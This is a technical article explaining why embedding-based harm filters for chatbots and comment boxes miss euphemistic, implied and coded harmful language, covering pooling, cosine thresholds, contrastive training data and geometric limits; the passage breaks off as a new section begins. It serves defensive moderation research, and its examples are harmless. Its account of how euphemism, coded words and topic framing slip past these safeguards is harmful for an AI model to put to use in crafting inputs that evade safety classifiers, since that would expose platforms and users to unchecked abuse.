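# Why embedding-based harm classifiers miss euphemistic and indirect harmful language

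## How a sentence embedding becomes a harm classifier

An embedding-based harm classifier decides whether a text is harmful from its sentence embedding, a vector, usually of several hundred numbers, that represents a sentence or short text. Operators place such classifiers in front of a chatbot to stop harmful requests before the chatbot answers them, or behind a comment box to pick out abusive posts. A neural network called an embedding model, or sentence encoder, produces the embedding. Developers train this network so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The classifier uses only this vector, and its decision depends on where the vector lies.

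The design is fast, takes little compute, and catches many rewordings that a list of forbidden words would miss. But it can miss a harmful text that uses a mild expression for the harmful thing, or that leaves the harmful thing unsaid for the reader to infer. This failure can arise at several steps between the text and the verdict.

### From text to vector

The embedding model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. Each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so "fired" gets one vector in "they fired fifty people" and another in "they fired the clay pots". *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent Google model of this kind. The model has 308 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and its 24 layers turn each token into a vector of 768 numbers.

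A text of twelve tokens now has twelve vectors, and the filter needs one. Pooling does the combining. The commonest rule takes the average of the token vectors $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_n$:

$$\mathbf{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i$$

EmbeddingGemma averages in this way, then passes the result through two linear maps that expand it to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768. Other models keep only the vector of the first or last token, or take the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which shaped much of today's practice, tested first-token, average and maximum pooling and made the average its default. The choice matters for a filter because harm often depends on a word or two. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry,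 while maximum pooling preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers.

It can be hard to tell which pooling rule a filter uses. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), which describes a filter for chatbot prompts, gives the averaging formula, but the configuration file of its embedding model, BAAI's *bge-small-en-v1.5*, turns on first-token pooling and turns off averaging. Models also differ in how much text they accept. The small and popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts its input at 256 tokens (Ronchetti, 2026, *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*), so any text after that does not affect the vector.

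The next step is normalisation: dividing the vector by its own length, so that every text ends up with a vector of length one. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) calls this standard practice in applications of text embeddings. Only the direction of the vector then counts, and the usual measure of how far two directions agree is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

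Two invented vectors, $\mathbf{u} = (3, 4)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (8, 6)$, show how cosine similarity works. Multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives $3 \times 8 + 4 \times 6 = 48$. Their lengths are $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ and $\sqrt{64+36} = 10$, so the cosine similarity is $48/(5 \times 10) = 0.96$. Normalising the vectors first gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and multiplying and adding those gives 0.96 directly. The score doesn't depend on $\mathbf{v}$ being twice as long as $\mathbf{u}$. Two vectors at right angles score 0, and two that point the same way score 1.

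The filter computes a score from the vector, using cosine similarity or another calculation, and blocks or flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

However, a cosine similarity has no fixed meaning across embedding models. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) paired prompts at random and found that the average similarity was 0.092 in one model and 0.721 in another. They corrected for this with $(\cos - m)/(1 - m)$, where $m$ is the random-pair average. On that corrected scale, a raw similarity of 0.80 becomes 0.78 in the first model and 0.28 in the second. An operator who changes the embedding model but keeps the old threshold therefore changes how strict the filter is.

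### Three decision rules

The simplest rule compares the new text with stored examples of harm. The operator embeds a collection of known harmful texts, giving vectors $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_N$, and blocks a new text with vector $\mathbf{x}$ if its best match is close enough:

$$\max_i \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{h}_i) \geq \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends this arrangement partly because it is easy to update. When a new kind of attack appears, the operator adds its vector to the database and retrains nothing. The paper also lists detecting paraphrased attacks as a benefit, but this works only if the embedding model places the paraphrase near a vector already in the database.

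A refinement stores harmless examples too and lets the nearest ones vote. kNNGuard, the system that Ronchetti audited, keeps 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts and consults the 13 closest to each new text. (The full system also applies the same rule to the internal activations of a language model. Its embedding branch alone fits the definition used here.) With $d_i = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z}_i)$ as the distance to stored example $\mathbf{z}_i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a rejected prompt and 0 for an allowed one, the score is

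$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

with both sums running over the nearest examples. Closer neighbours weigh more. One rejected prompt at distance 0.1 has weight 10 and exactly balances two allowed prompts at distance 0.2, with weight 5 each, for a score of 0.5.

A classifier can also average the vectors of a whole class into a centroid and measure how far a new text is from it. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built such a filter for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export control. They averaged the vectors of 86 permitted questions into a centroid $\mathbf{C}$ and refused any query $\mathbf{q}$ with $\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{C}) < T$, choosing the threshold $T$ that gave the best accuracy on their training questions. Their filter blocks text that is far from the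 permitted topic, whereas a harm filter blocks text that is close to the centroid of the harmful class. Filtering harm this way is harder because questions about export control resemble one another while threats, fraud and slurs do not, and the average of very different texts may not be close to any of them.

The remaining rule is a trained classifier. Given some thousands of vectors with labels, an algorithm learns which directions in the space go with harm. Logistic regression is the standard choice:

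$$p(\text{harmful} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in the embedding, $b$ is a constant, and training sets both. The filter blocks the text if $p \geq \tau$, which divides the embedding space in two with a flat boundary. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) used logistic regression to sort Arabic prompts into safe and unsafe, and Reflex-Guard offers it alongside six other classifiers. Because the weights are learned, logistic regression can give little weight to directions that track the topic and a lot to a direction that tracks hostility. A plain cosine comparison can't adjust the weights this way, because every number in the vector counts according to its size.

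Under all of these rules, two texts with the same vector get the same verdict. Later steps in the pipeline cannot recover anything the embedding model left out.

### Why operators choose it, and the alternatives

Much of the speed comes from computing each vector only once. Reimers and Gurevych calculated the time saved in finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. The language model BERT, which takes in two sentences at a time, needs 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on the graphics card they used. With sentence embeddings, the same search needs 10,000 runs, which take about five seconds, and a hundredth of a second of cosine arithmetic. A filter therefore needs only one run of a small network for each incoming message, however many stored examples the operator compares the message with.

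Embedding classifiers are also cheap to run. Rzepka and colleagues wanted to filter out irrelevant questions before they reached a language model that is billed per use, and they ran their filter on a laptop. Embedding classifiers can also protect privacy, but only if the embedding model runs locally. Ahmed and colleagues stress that a filter on the operator's own machines keeps users' prompts away from outside moderation services, which matters in medicine, finance and law. An operator who uses a hosted model, such as the OpenAI model tested in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, sends every message it checks to an outside company.

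The oldest alternative is the word list, which blocks any text containing a forbidden term. Rzepka and colleagues describe such lists as fast and transparent, with few false alarms, but brittle because they miss synonyms, misspellings and paraphrases. Embedding filters were introduced largely to catch these.

Guard models are among the harm classifiers that need the most compute. A guard model is a language model that reads the text itself and labels it safe or unsafe. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) established the usual design. The model receives a list of risk categories with the conversation and classifies both the user's prompt and the chatbot's response, and developers can rewrite the categories to suit their application. Ronchetti says guard models typically have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and *GLiGuard* (2026) compares against some with up to 27 billion. Even a guard model with 7 billion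 parameters is more than twenty times the size of EmbeddingGemma.

A probe is easy to confuse with an embedding filter. It is a small classifier, often logistic regression, trained on the internal activations of a large language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses probes because the main model has already computed those activations while producing its answer, so the check adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also presents probes as a way to avoid the delay and expense of monitors that process text. The final arithmetic is the same as in an embedding filter, but a probe takes its vector from a large model working on the user's request, while an embedding filter takes it from a separate, usually much smaller network that developers trained to judge similarity. Good results for probes are therefore weak evidence about embedding filters.

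### Kinds of rewording

A message can be reworded in several different ways, and a filter may work on one and fail on another. As a harmless example, suppose a company wants to flag every message saying that people have lost their jobs.

| Kind | Example | How the message conveys the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They fired fifty people. | The usual word for it |
| Paraphrase | They dismissed fifty staff. | Other words with the same plain meaning |
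| Euphemism | They let fifty people go. | A mild expression that most speakers understand |
| Implied meaning | Fifty desks were empty on Monday. | An inference that the reader has to make |
| Coded word | They gave fifty people a window seat. | A private agreement among colleagues that "window seat" means dismissal |
| Harmless-looking framing | In chapter three of the novel, they fired fifty people. | The usual word, in a setting that makes it look innocent |

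A reader needs only a dictionary to understand the paraphrase. To understand the euphemism, the reader also needs the rest of the sentence, because "let go" can also mean releasing a rope. But the euphemistic sense is widely known, so any embedding model trained on a large body of English has seen it many times. A euphemism in long use can even become the ordinary word. A model can learn the coded sense of "window seat" only if its training text included the group's own conversations. Otherwise, it will treat the phrase as being about trains and aeroplanes.

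Even human readers can miss implied meaning, because it depends on context outside the text. Fifty empty desks could mean mass dismissals, a public holiday, a flu outbreak or a move to another floor. Someone who read about the company's finances on Friday will draw the right conclusion, but a stranger may not.

Framing, by contrast, leaves the telltale word in place and changes the text around it. That text may disguise harmful language, or it may be genuine. People do write novels about offices, and flagging a chapter from one is a false positive.

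Researchers who test filters by rewording text call it a label flip when the classification changes but the meaning does not. The term suits paraphrases, and euphemisms nearly as well, but it fits implied meaning poorly. "Fifty desks were empty" does not strictly mean that anyone lost a job, so it may be defensible for a filter to pass it.

### Measuring a filter

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every harmful text scores higher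 than every harmless one.

These metrics can diverge sharply when harm is rare, as it is in most real traffic. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 3.7% of the items were harmful. At that rate, 1,000 messages would include 37 harmful and 963 harmless ones. A filter that caught 30 of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 48 of the others would have a recall of 81% and a false alarm rate of only 5%. But 48 of its 78 alarms would be false, so its precision would be 38% and its F1 0.52. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 94.5%, lower than the 96.3% of a filter that never flags anything. The paper therefore gives F1 more weight than accuracy or AUC.

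AUC also does not depend on the threshold, so a filter can rank texts well and still miss most of the harm because its threshold is badly set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An embedding filter with a linear classifier also relies on a threshold, so its operator has the same reason to check that threshold against local data.

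### Where the harmful meaning can go missing

A filter may pass a harmful text for three reasons. The embedding model may have given the text nearly the same vector as a harmless one, so the harmful meaning is missing from the vector. The vector may contain the harmful meaning, but the classifier never learned to use that direction or its threshold is too high. Or the harmful meaning may be missing from the text itself, as with the empty desks, where the words alone do not establish what happened.

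Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the vector lacks the harmful meaning, changing the classifier won't help, and the embedding model has to change. If the vector contains the meaning but the classifier fails to use it, better training examples, a different decision rule or a new threshold may be enough. If the text itself lacks the meaning, the filter needs other information, such as earlier messages or the speaker's identity.

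It is hard to tell whether a meaning is missing from the text, missing from the vector, or present in the vector but missed by the classifier. Ronchetti also tried kNNGuard on a task unrelated to harm, checking whether an answer agrees with its source passage. On short inputs, where no text had been cut off, the embedding branch did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52. The same voting rule scored above 0.99 on a language model's activations, so the text evidently contained enough information. Ronchetti concludes that such agreement is too subtle for text embeddings to capture. That may well be right, but a vote among 100 stored examples would also fail if the information lay in a few directions that barely affect the cosine. A classifier trained on many labelled vectors would be a fairer test. If it succeeded on new texts, the vector must contain the information. Failure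 would make absence more likely, but a different classifier or more data might still succeed. To test whether the meaning is in the text at all, researchers could show people "fifty desks were empty on Monday" without context and count how many think of dismissals.

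## Why a sentence vector can lose the harmful meaning

Developers usually build an embedding model by taking a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and training it further so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The earlier training exposes the model to plenty of euphemism and insinuation. How much of that meaning the sentence vector keeps depends largely on the later training, which determines how much a given difference between texts changes the vector.

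### Contrastive training and its pairs

The later stage is usually contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of texts that should count as similar and process them in batches. For each text in a batch, training pulls its vector towards the vector of its partner and pushes it away from the partners of all the other texts. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give the loss for text $i$, the quantity that training reduces, as

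$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_i^+)/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j^+)/t}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the vector of the text, $\mathbf{h}_i^+$ is the vector of its partner, $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $t$ is the temperature, a constant that SimCSE sets to 0.05. The loss is close to zero when the text is much more similar to its own partner than to anything else in the batch.

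An invented example shows how this affects a euphemism. In a batch of 64 pairs, "They let fifty people go" is paired with "They dismissed fifty staff", at a cosine of 0.8. The other 63 partners are about recipes, football and the weather, each at a cosine of 0.3. The loss is then $\log(1 + 63e^{-10})$, or about 0.003, so training has almost nothing left to correct. If "They let fifty people go home early" is added as a text to push away, at a cosine of 0.75, the loss rises to 0.315, about 110 times as much. More than 99% of the push away from non-matching texts then comes from that sentence.

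If the batch never includes the sentence about going home early, its cosine similarity to the dismissal could be 0.75 or 0.95 without changing the loss. Contrastive training reliably separates two sentences only if the training pairs contain that contrast, or contrasts similar enough for the separation to carry over.

Researchers call a near miss of this kind a hard negative. Gao and colleagues took theirs from natural language inference data, in which annotators read a sentence and write one statement that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. They used the true statement as the sentence's partner and the false one as its hard negative. On STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, adding the hard negatives raised the model's correlation with the ratings from 84.9 to 86.2 (out of 100).

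The choice of partners mattered more. With the same loss, the score was 84.9 when the partners were true statements and 77.6 when they were false ones. Paraphrases made by machine translation scored 78.7, below the 82.5 from pairing each sentence with itself and adding random noise inside the network. The researchers suggest that the true statements worked well partly because they share few words with the original (39% overlap, against 55% for the machine paraphrases). Such pairs make the vector depend less on exact wording.

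None of these pairs marks anything as harmful. *Composition-contrastive Learning for Sentence Embeddings* (2023) argues that the loss repels all the other texts in a batch alike and so leaves groups of related texts poorly separated. If two threats belong to different pairs in the same batch, training pushes them apart, although a harm filter would work better if they were close together. *CSE-SFP* (2025) likewise describes the method as clustering at the level of single samples, and calls the construction of the positive pairs particularly critical.

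Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *One Sentence, Two Embeddings*, tested how much the training pairs affect a model's ability to capture implied meaning. They compared SimCSE models trained on standard inference data with SimCSE models trained on INLI, a dataset that also pairs texts with what they imply. In one INLI example, Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie answers that she is too tired. The explicit conclusion is that Sophie claims to be tired, and the implied one is that she would rather not go. A conclusion was classified as following from the text if the cosine similarity between their embeddings was above a threshold.

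| Type of conclusion | Accuracy after standard inference data | Accuracy after INLI |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 79.8% | 90.6% |
| Implied | 49.0% | 69.1% |
| Neutral (same situation, does not follow) | 74.3% | 66.9% |

Part of the gain must come from familiarity with the dataset, because the test texts and the new training pairs both came from it, and accuracy on explicit conclusions rose too. But accuracy on implied conclusions rose almost twice as much. Accuracy fell on neutral statements, such as "The party will take place outside". This is a risk for filters, because training pairs that bring implied meanings closer can also bring harmless statements about the same situation closer.

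Oda and colleagues attribute much of the problem to giving each sentence only one vector. They built a model that produces two, one for the explicit meaning and one for the implied. But at least on this test, the number of vectors mattered far less than the training pairs. Changing the training data raised average accuracy from 67.7% to 79.4%, and the best two-vector model raised it only to 80.4%.

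The effect can also carry over to expressions outside the training data. *IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon et al., 2026) trained embedding models on 22 English idioms that also have a literal use, such as "break the ice". The hard negatives contained the same idiom in the opposite sense. The models got better at matching meanings for 75 other idioms. So a developer does not need to list every euphemism in advance, although dictionary idioms are easier than coded words.

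### What the usual training data rewards

If the pairs matter this much, the contents of the usual datasets should predict what embedding models miss. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that these datasets overwhelmingly reward surface meaning (shared words, shared topic and literal equivalence).

The similarity datasets used to train embedding models contain sentence pairs with human ratings, which mostly reflect how closely one sentence paraphrases the other. In inference datasets, many pairs differ only in vocabulary or grammar, as when a boy jumping on a skateboard becomes a boy doing a skateboarding trick. Retrieval datasets, which dominate large-scale training, match a search query with a passage that answers it, so a model can do well by matching topics and words. Combining these datasets adds variety but still provides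 few examples of hints, attitudes or social signals. Training on slightly altered copies of the same sentence, as SimCSE does in its simplest form, teaches the network to ignore small changes of form and gives it no information about intent.

The emphasis on topic causes a harm filter to flag harmless text and miss harmful text. A threat, a news report about it and a reply condemning it share a topic, and a search engine should return all three for the same query. Retrieval training therefore tends to place their vectors close together, but the filter has to separate the threat from the other two. "Fifty desks were empty on Monday" can be an indirect reference to dismissals, but its topic places it with text about office attendance and furniture, far from text about dismissals.

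Sun and colleagues distinguish three levels at which meaning goes beyond the literal words:

- At the level of the utterance, a sentence can suggest something or take it for granted. "Bart managed to pass the test" suggests that his success was unexpected, and "Sam quit smoking" presupposes that Sam used to smoke.
- At the level of the speaker, wording conveys stance: how the speaker evaluates the subject, whose side the speaker takes and how strongly.
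- At the level of society, an accent, a dialect form or a choice of word signals membership of a group. The same form can sound friendly in one setting and carry a stigma in another.

They offer the levels as a way to organise the phenomena and do not claim the list is complete. Harmful language can use all of these levels. A veiled threat works mainly through what the utterance suggests, contempt in polite wording works through stance, and a coded word depends on a meaning that a group has agreed on.

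Sun and colleagues argue that embeddings often come first in a larger system, so if the vectors leave out intent or stance, the later components may never receive the relevant texts. Critics could object that search, recommendation and clustering need only surface meaning, and that modelling anything deeper would take more resources for little benefit. They could also object that large language models handle context and inference better, so embeddings should stay lightweight and general. Sun and colleagues acknowledge both positions and do not want embeddings to take over complex reasoning.

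How much this matters for moderation depends on how the filters are arranged. If an embedding filter is the only check, or sends only suspicious messages to a guard model, a veiled threat that it misses gets no further check. If the guard model checks every message, a threat missed by the embedding filter does little harm because the guard model can still catch it.

The argument about training data is plausible, but Sun and colleagues support it with descriptions of the datasets and examples, not a count of the pairs that involve implied meaning. The INLI comparison is more direct evidence because it measures the effect of changing the training pairs. The low word overlap in inference pairs also suggests that "surface" covers more than word matching, and standard training does teach models to recognise literal paraphrases.

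Sun and colleagues found that many smaller models barely beat a word-counting baseline. They also concede that embedding models do better when an implied meaning comes with characteristic words or phrasing. A familiar euphemism such as "let go" has such wording, but the empty desks example has no stock phrase that a model could learn to associate with dismissals.

### Dilution by averaging

Even if the network has captured the harmful meaning of a word, pooling can weaken it. Suppose one direction in the embedding space corresponds to threat, and one token has strength 1 in that direction while the others have 0. The average over $n$ tokens then has strength $1/n$, which is 0.2 for a 5-token text and 0.025 for a 40-token text. A linear classifier would need eight times the weight on that direction to get the same contribution from the longer text.

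Normalisation changes these figures, but the telling token's signal is still weaker in the longer text. If all the token vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, their average is short, and dividing by its length raises the strengths to 0.45 and 0.16. If all the vectors except the telling token's point the same way, the strengths stay close to their original values, at 0.24 and 0.026.

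Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a similar result for texts made of several sentences. Let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the sentences of a text, and $C_{\text{mean}}$ the average distance between each sentence and the normalised average of them all. For $k$ sentences,

$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

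A text's vector resembles its individual sentences less when their content is more varied. If ten sentences are an average distance of 0.1 from one another, the text's vector is an average distance of 0.046 from them. If the average distance between the sentences is 0.5, the vector's average distance from them rises to 0.26.

A filter often has to catch a single sentence that differs from the rest, and an average distance can hide how poorly the text's vector represents that sentence. Suppose nine harmless sentences share one vector and a harmful tenth lies at right angles to them. The text's vector has a cosine of 0.99 with the harmless sentences and 0.11 with the harmful one, yet the average distance $C_{\text{mean}}$ is only 0.09, which suggests that the vector summarizes the text well. A filter that compares whole texts with stored harmful sentences would have little chance of flagging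 this text.

Real models encode a text as a whole instead of averaging separate sentence vectors, so the researchers also tested bge-large, a widely used embedding model. They took groups of ten sentences from scientific papers, either consecutive, further apart or random, and encoded each group as one text. Again, the more varied the sentences in a group were, the further the group's vector tended to be from the vectors of its sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. From this and other experiments, the researchers conclude that changes of subject within a text matter more than its length. The harmful meaning of a long, angry message on one subject may therefore survive pooling better than that of a short message with an insult among pleasantries.

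The calculation with a single telling token is only an illustration, because it treats the token vectors as independent. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current embedding models, a mechanism called attention lets each token's vector draw on the others. In "They let fifty people go", the vectors for "fifty" and "people" can also reflect dismissal, in which case averaging the five tokens doesn't divide the signal by five. *LMK > CLS* (2026) states that averaging dilutes salient features but also combines many token vectors that each draw on the whole text, which may work better than relying on a single summary token.

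*Why Mean Pooling Works* measured how often averaging makes differently spread sets of token vectors look alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst, the language model BERT scored 0.396 on pairs of Wikipedia texts. GTE-base, a model built from BERT by contrastive training, scored 0.018. The researchers found that a text's token vectors cluster closely around their average in contrastively trained models. They suggest this is because contrastive training evaluates only the averaged vector. The one exception among the models they tested was the popular all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which scored 0.313, worse than the 0.242 of the language model it came from.

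These results make simple dilution a less convincing explanation for most modern models, but they do not rule out a loss of harmful meaning. The researchers compared random Wikipedia texts, which mostly cover different subjects, whereas a filter often has to distinguish texts that differ in one phrase. The measurement would also look good whether token vectors clustered because attention spread the meaning of the word that signals harm to the other tokens or because the common topic outweighed that meaning.

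In IdioLink, a more direct comparison, Golan Hashiloni and colleagues gave 24 embedding models a short text containing an idiom and had them retrieve texts with the same meaning. For the query, they used either the model's ordinary sentence vector or an average of only the idiom's token vectors, taken after the model had processed the whole text. Averaging only the idiom's tokens raised the average share of correct results by about 12 percentage points, counting only as many top results as there were correct answers. For Contriever, a small retrieval model, the share rose from 9.6% to 38.4%. The idiom's token vectors evidently contained meaning that the ordinary sentence vector obscured, even though the texts were only one or two sentences long.

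The method didn't help every model, and one fell from 37.5% to 12.7%. It also relied on annotations that marked the idiom in advance. A filter has no such annotations, and finding the words that signal harm is much of its task.

Very common words may add to the problem. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) found that averaged text embeddings varied very little, and attributed this to the same tokens recurring across texts. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly report that large language models used as embedding models without further training produce vectors that align with frequent but uninformative tokens. They argue that this suppresses finer distinctions of meaning. Contrastive training may correct some of this, so the finding applies most clearly to operators who take vectors straight from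 a general language model.

### When a harmful text has a harmless neighbour

Poor training pairs and dilution can both leave a harmful text very close to a harmless one. How much this hurts a classifier follows from the geometry. For two vectors of length one,

$$\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{v}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})$$

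so the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})}$. A harmful and a harmless text with a cosine of 0.95 lie $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.316$ apart. Two harmful paraphrases with a cosine of 0.6 lie $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.894$ apart, almost three times as far. Such a pattern is quite possible if the harmless text repeats most of the harmful text's words while the paraphrase repeats hardly any.

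If a filter compares new texts with a single stored harmful example, a threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase, at a similarity of 0.6, will also flag the harmless text, at 0.95. More stored examples may help, but only if one of them lies closer to the paraphrase than to any harmless text.

A linear classifier is more flexible, but small distances limit it as well. Its score is $s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

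$$|s(\mathbf{u}) - s(\mathbf{v})| = |\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})| \leq \|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|$$

The score changes by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the texts. In logistic regression, this score is the logit, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 10% gives a logit of −2.197 and 90% gives +2.197, a difference of 4.39. To give the harmless text 10% and the harmful one 90% across a distance of 0.316, the weight vector must have a length of at least $4.39/0.316 = 13.9$. That length is enough only if $\mathbf{w}$ points straight from the harmless text to the harmful one. At an angle of 60 degrees to that line, the minimum doubles to 27.8.

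Long weight vectors make the classifier sensitive to other differences too. With weights of length 13.9, the logits of the two harmful paraphrases could differ by up to 12.4, enough to put them on opposite sides of almost any threshold. To keep the difference below 1, the line joining the paraphrases' vectors must be within about 5 degrees of a right angle to $\mathbf{w}$. Training can find such a direction for $\mathbf{w}$ if it has enough examples of both kinds, but common training methods also penalise long weight vectors, which makes it harder to distinguish sharply between close neighbours.

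The same limit applies beyond linear classifiers. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) derives it for any classifier whose score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs, which includes many neural networks. The paper also notes that the bound limits how wide a margin the classifier can have for a given sensitivity, but does not make errors inevitable, because a classifier can always separate two distinct vectors.

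So a harmful and a harmless text can have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and still differ consistently along one direction. If many such pairs differ along the same direction, a trained classifier can use that difference, even though it barely affects the cosine. The experiments in *CANDOR* support both the bound and the objection. They use medical images, so the error rates do not transfer to text, but the geometry is the same. Linear classifiers missed disease in 30.1% of the diseased chest X-rays that lay closer to disease-free X-rays than to other diseased ones, compared with 16.5% of the remaining diseased X-rays. For glaucoma, comparing nearest neighbours did little better than chance with a typical embedding model, but linear classifiers still detected the disease better than chance.

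Separating the training examples proves little, however, because in 768 dimensions a linear classifier can fit any assignment of labels to 769 vectors, barring special arrangements such as duplicates. An operator with a few hundred labelled messages could therefore get a perfect score on them even if the labels were random. A fair test needs new texts, preferably with different wording and topics.

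*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of dimensions in an embedding limits how many different sets of documents queries can bring to the top of a ranking. A general-purpose embedding has to support a huge number of ways of dividing texts, such as by topic, language and style, and nothing guarantees that it supports the division between harmful and harmless texts well. The limit does not prevent a classifier from separating the two, since that requires only one division.

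Harmful texts may not form one compact region either. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined the internal representations of guard classifiers, which are trained to recognise harm. In a classifier built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the harmful prompts were so dispersed that even small clusters of them were impure. If harmful prompts are that scattered in a model trained to detect them, a single centroid of harmful examples looks like a poor choice for a general-purpose embedding, which has had no such training.

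A cosine similarity of 0.95 does not always mean that two texts are unusually close, because the same value can mean different things in different models. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that random pairs of online comments averaged 0.924 with DeBERTa, a general language model. The researchers also cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, and their measure of overall similarity under BGE, a sentence encoder, rose from 0.452 for short excerpts to 0.612 for long ones. A threshold chosen on short messages may therefore flag too many long ones.

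Crowding alone does not make a model bad. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, the average distance between sentences was about 0.2 in one model and 0.8 in another, yet the models performed about equally well in practice. A filter's performance depends on whether its model places harmless texts closer to a known harmful example than paraphrases of that example.

### Limits of the text itself

A better embedding model or a better classifier can address all of these problems to some degree. Other problems would remain even for a guard model that reads every word, because the text does not contain the information needed for the right verdict. (Formal impossibility results for prompt defences exist too, *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) among them.)

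Suppose developers finish training a model in March, and in June a group of colleagues starts saying "window seat" to mean dismissal. Even a much larger guard model trained by March would have no basis for linking "They gave fifty people a window seat" to dismissal. Retraining on the group's later messages can fix this, but only after someone notices the new meaning, and groups also replace their coded words over time.

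The surrounding words can sometimes reveal the new sense. "They gave fifty people a window seat, and the union has called a strike" makes little sense as a remark about travel. A capable language model could infer that something bad had happened to the fifty people, and a sentence embedding might at least encode the labour dispute. The strict limit applies when the whole message also makes sense if read innocently.

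Adding a coded request for a "window seat" to a list of stored harmful examples can cause a filter to flag travellers' ordinary seat requests. The same words have a harmful and a harmless use, and no filter that reads only the text can tell them apart.

Suppose people send the ambiguous message "See you after school" 1,000 times, 100 times as a threat and 900 times as a friendly arrangement. A filter that always gives the same text the same verdict must either flag all 1,000 messages or pass them all. Flagging them all catches the 100 threats but raises 900 false alarms, for a precision of 10%. Passing them all misses every threat. Flagging half the messages at random would catch about 50 threats but also flag about 450 friendly messages, so precision would still be about 10%.

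The lowest possible error rate on this message is 10%, which the filter reaches by never flagging it. A perfectly calibrated model would give the message a harm probability of 0.10 every time, and neither more parameters nor more training data would improve on that. Whether the operator should flag it depends on how bad each mistake is. If a missed threat has a loss of $c_m$ and a false alarm has a loss of $c_f$, the average loss is $0.1c_m$ for passing the message and $0.9c_f$ for flagging it. Flagging is worthwhile only if a missed threat is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. To do better, the filter needs information from outside the message, such as whether the two pupils had quarrelled that morning.

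## How embedding models score on similarity and implied meaning

If topic and shared wording dominate a sentence vector, a harmful prompt should lie close to a harmless one that uses most of the same words. Kim and colleagues tested this on the vectors, without building a filter, in Safe-Embed, a workshop paper from August 2024. Their eleven embedding models are from an earlier generation, so the scores are a poor guide to the models an operator would install now. The study is still useful because it groups its results by what makes one prompt safe and the other unsafe.

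### Matched safe and unsafe prompts

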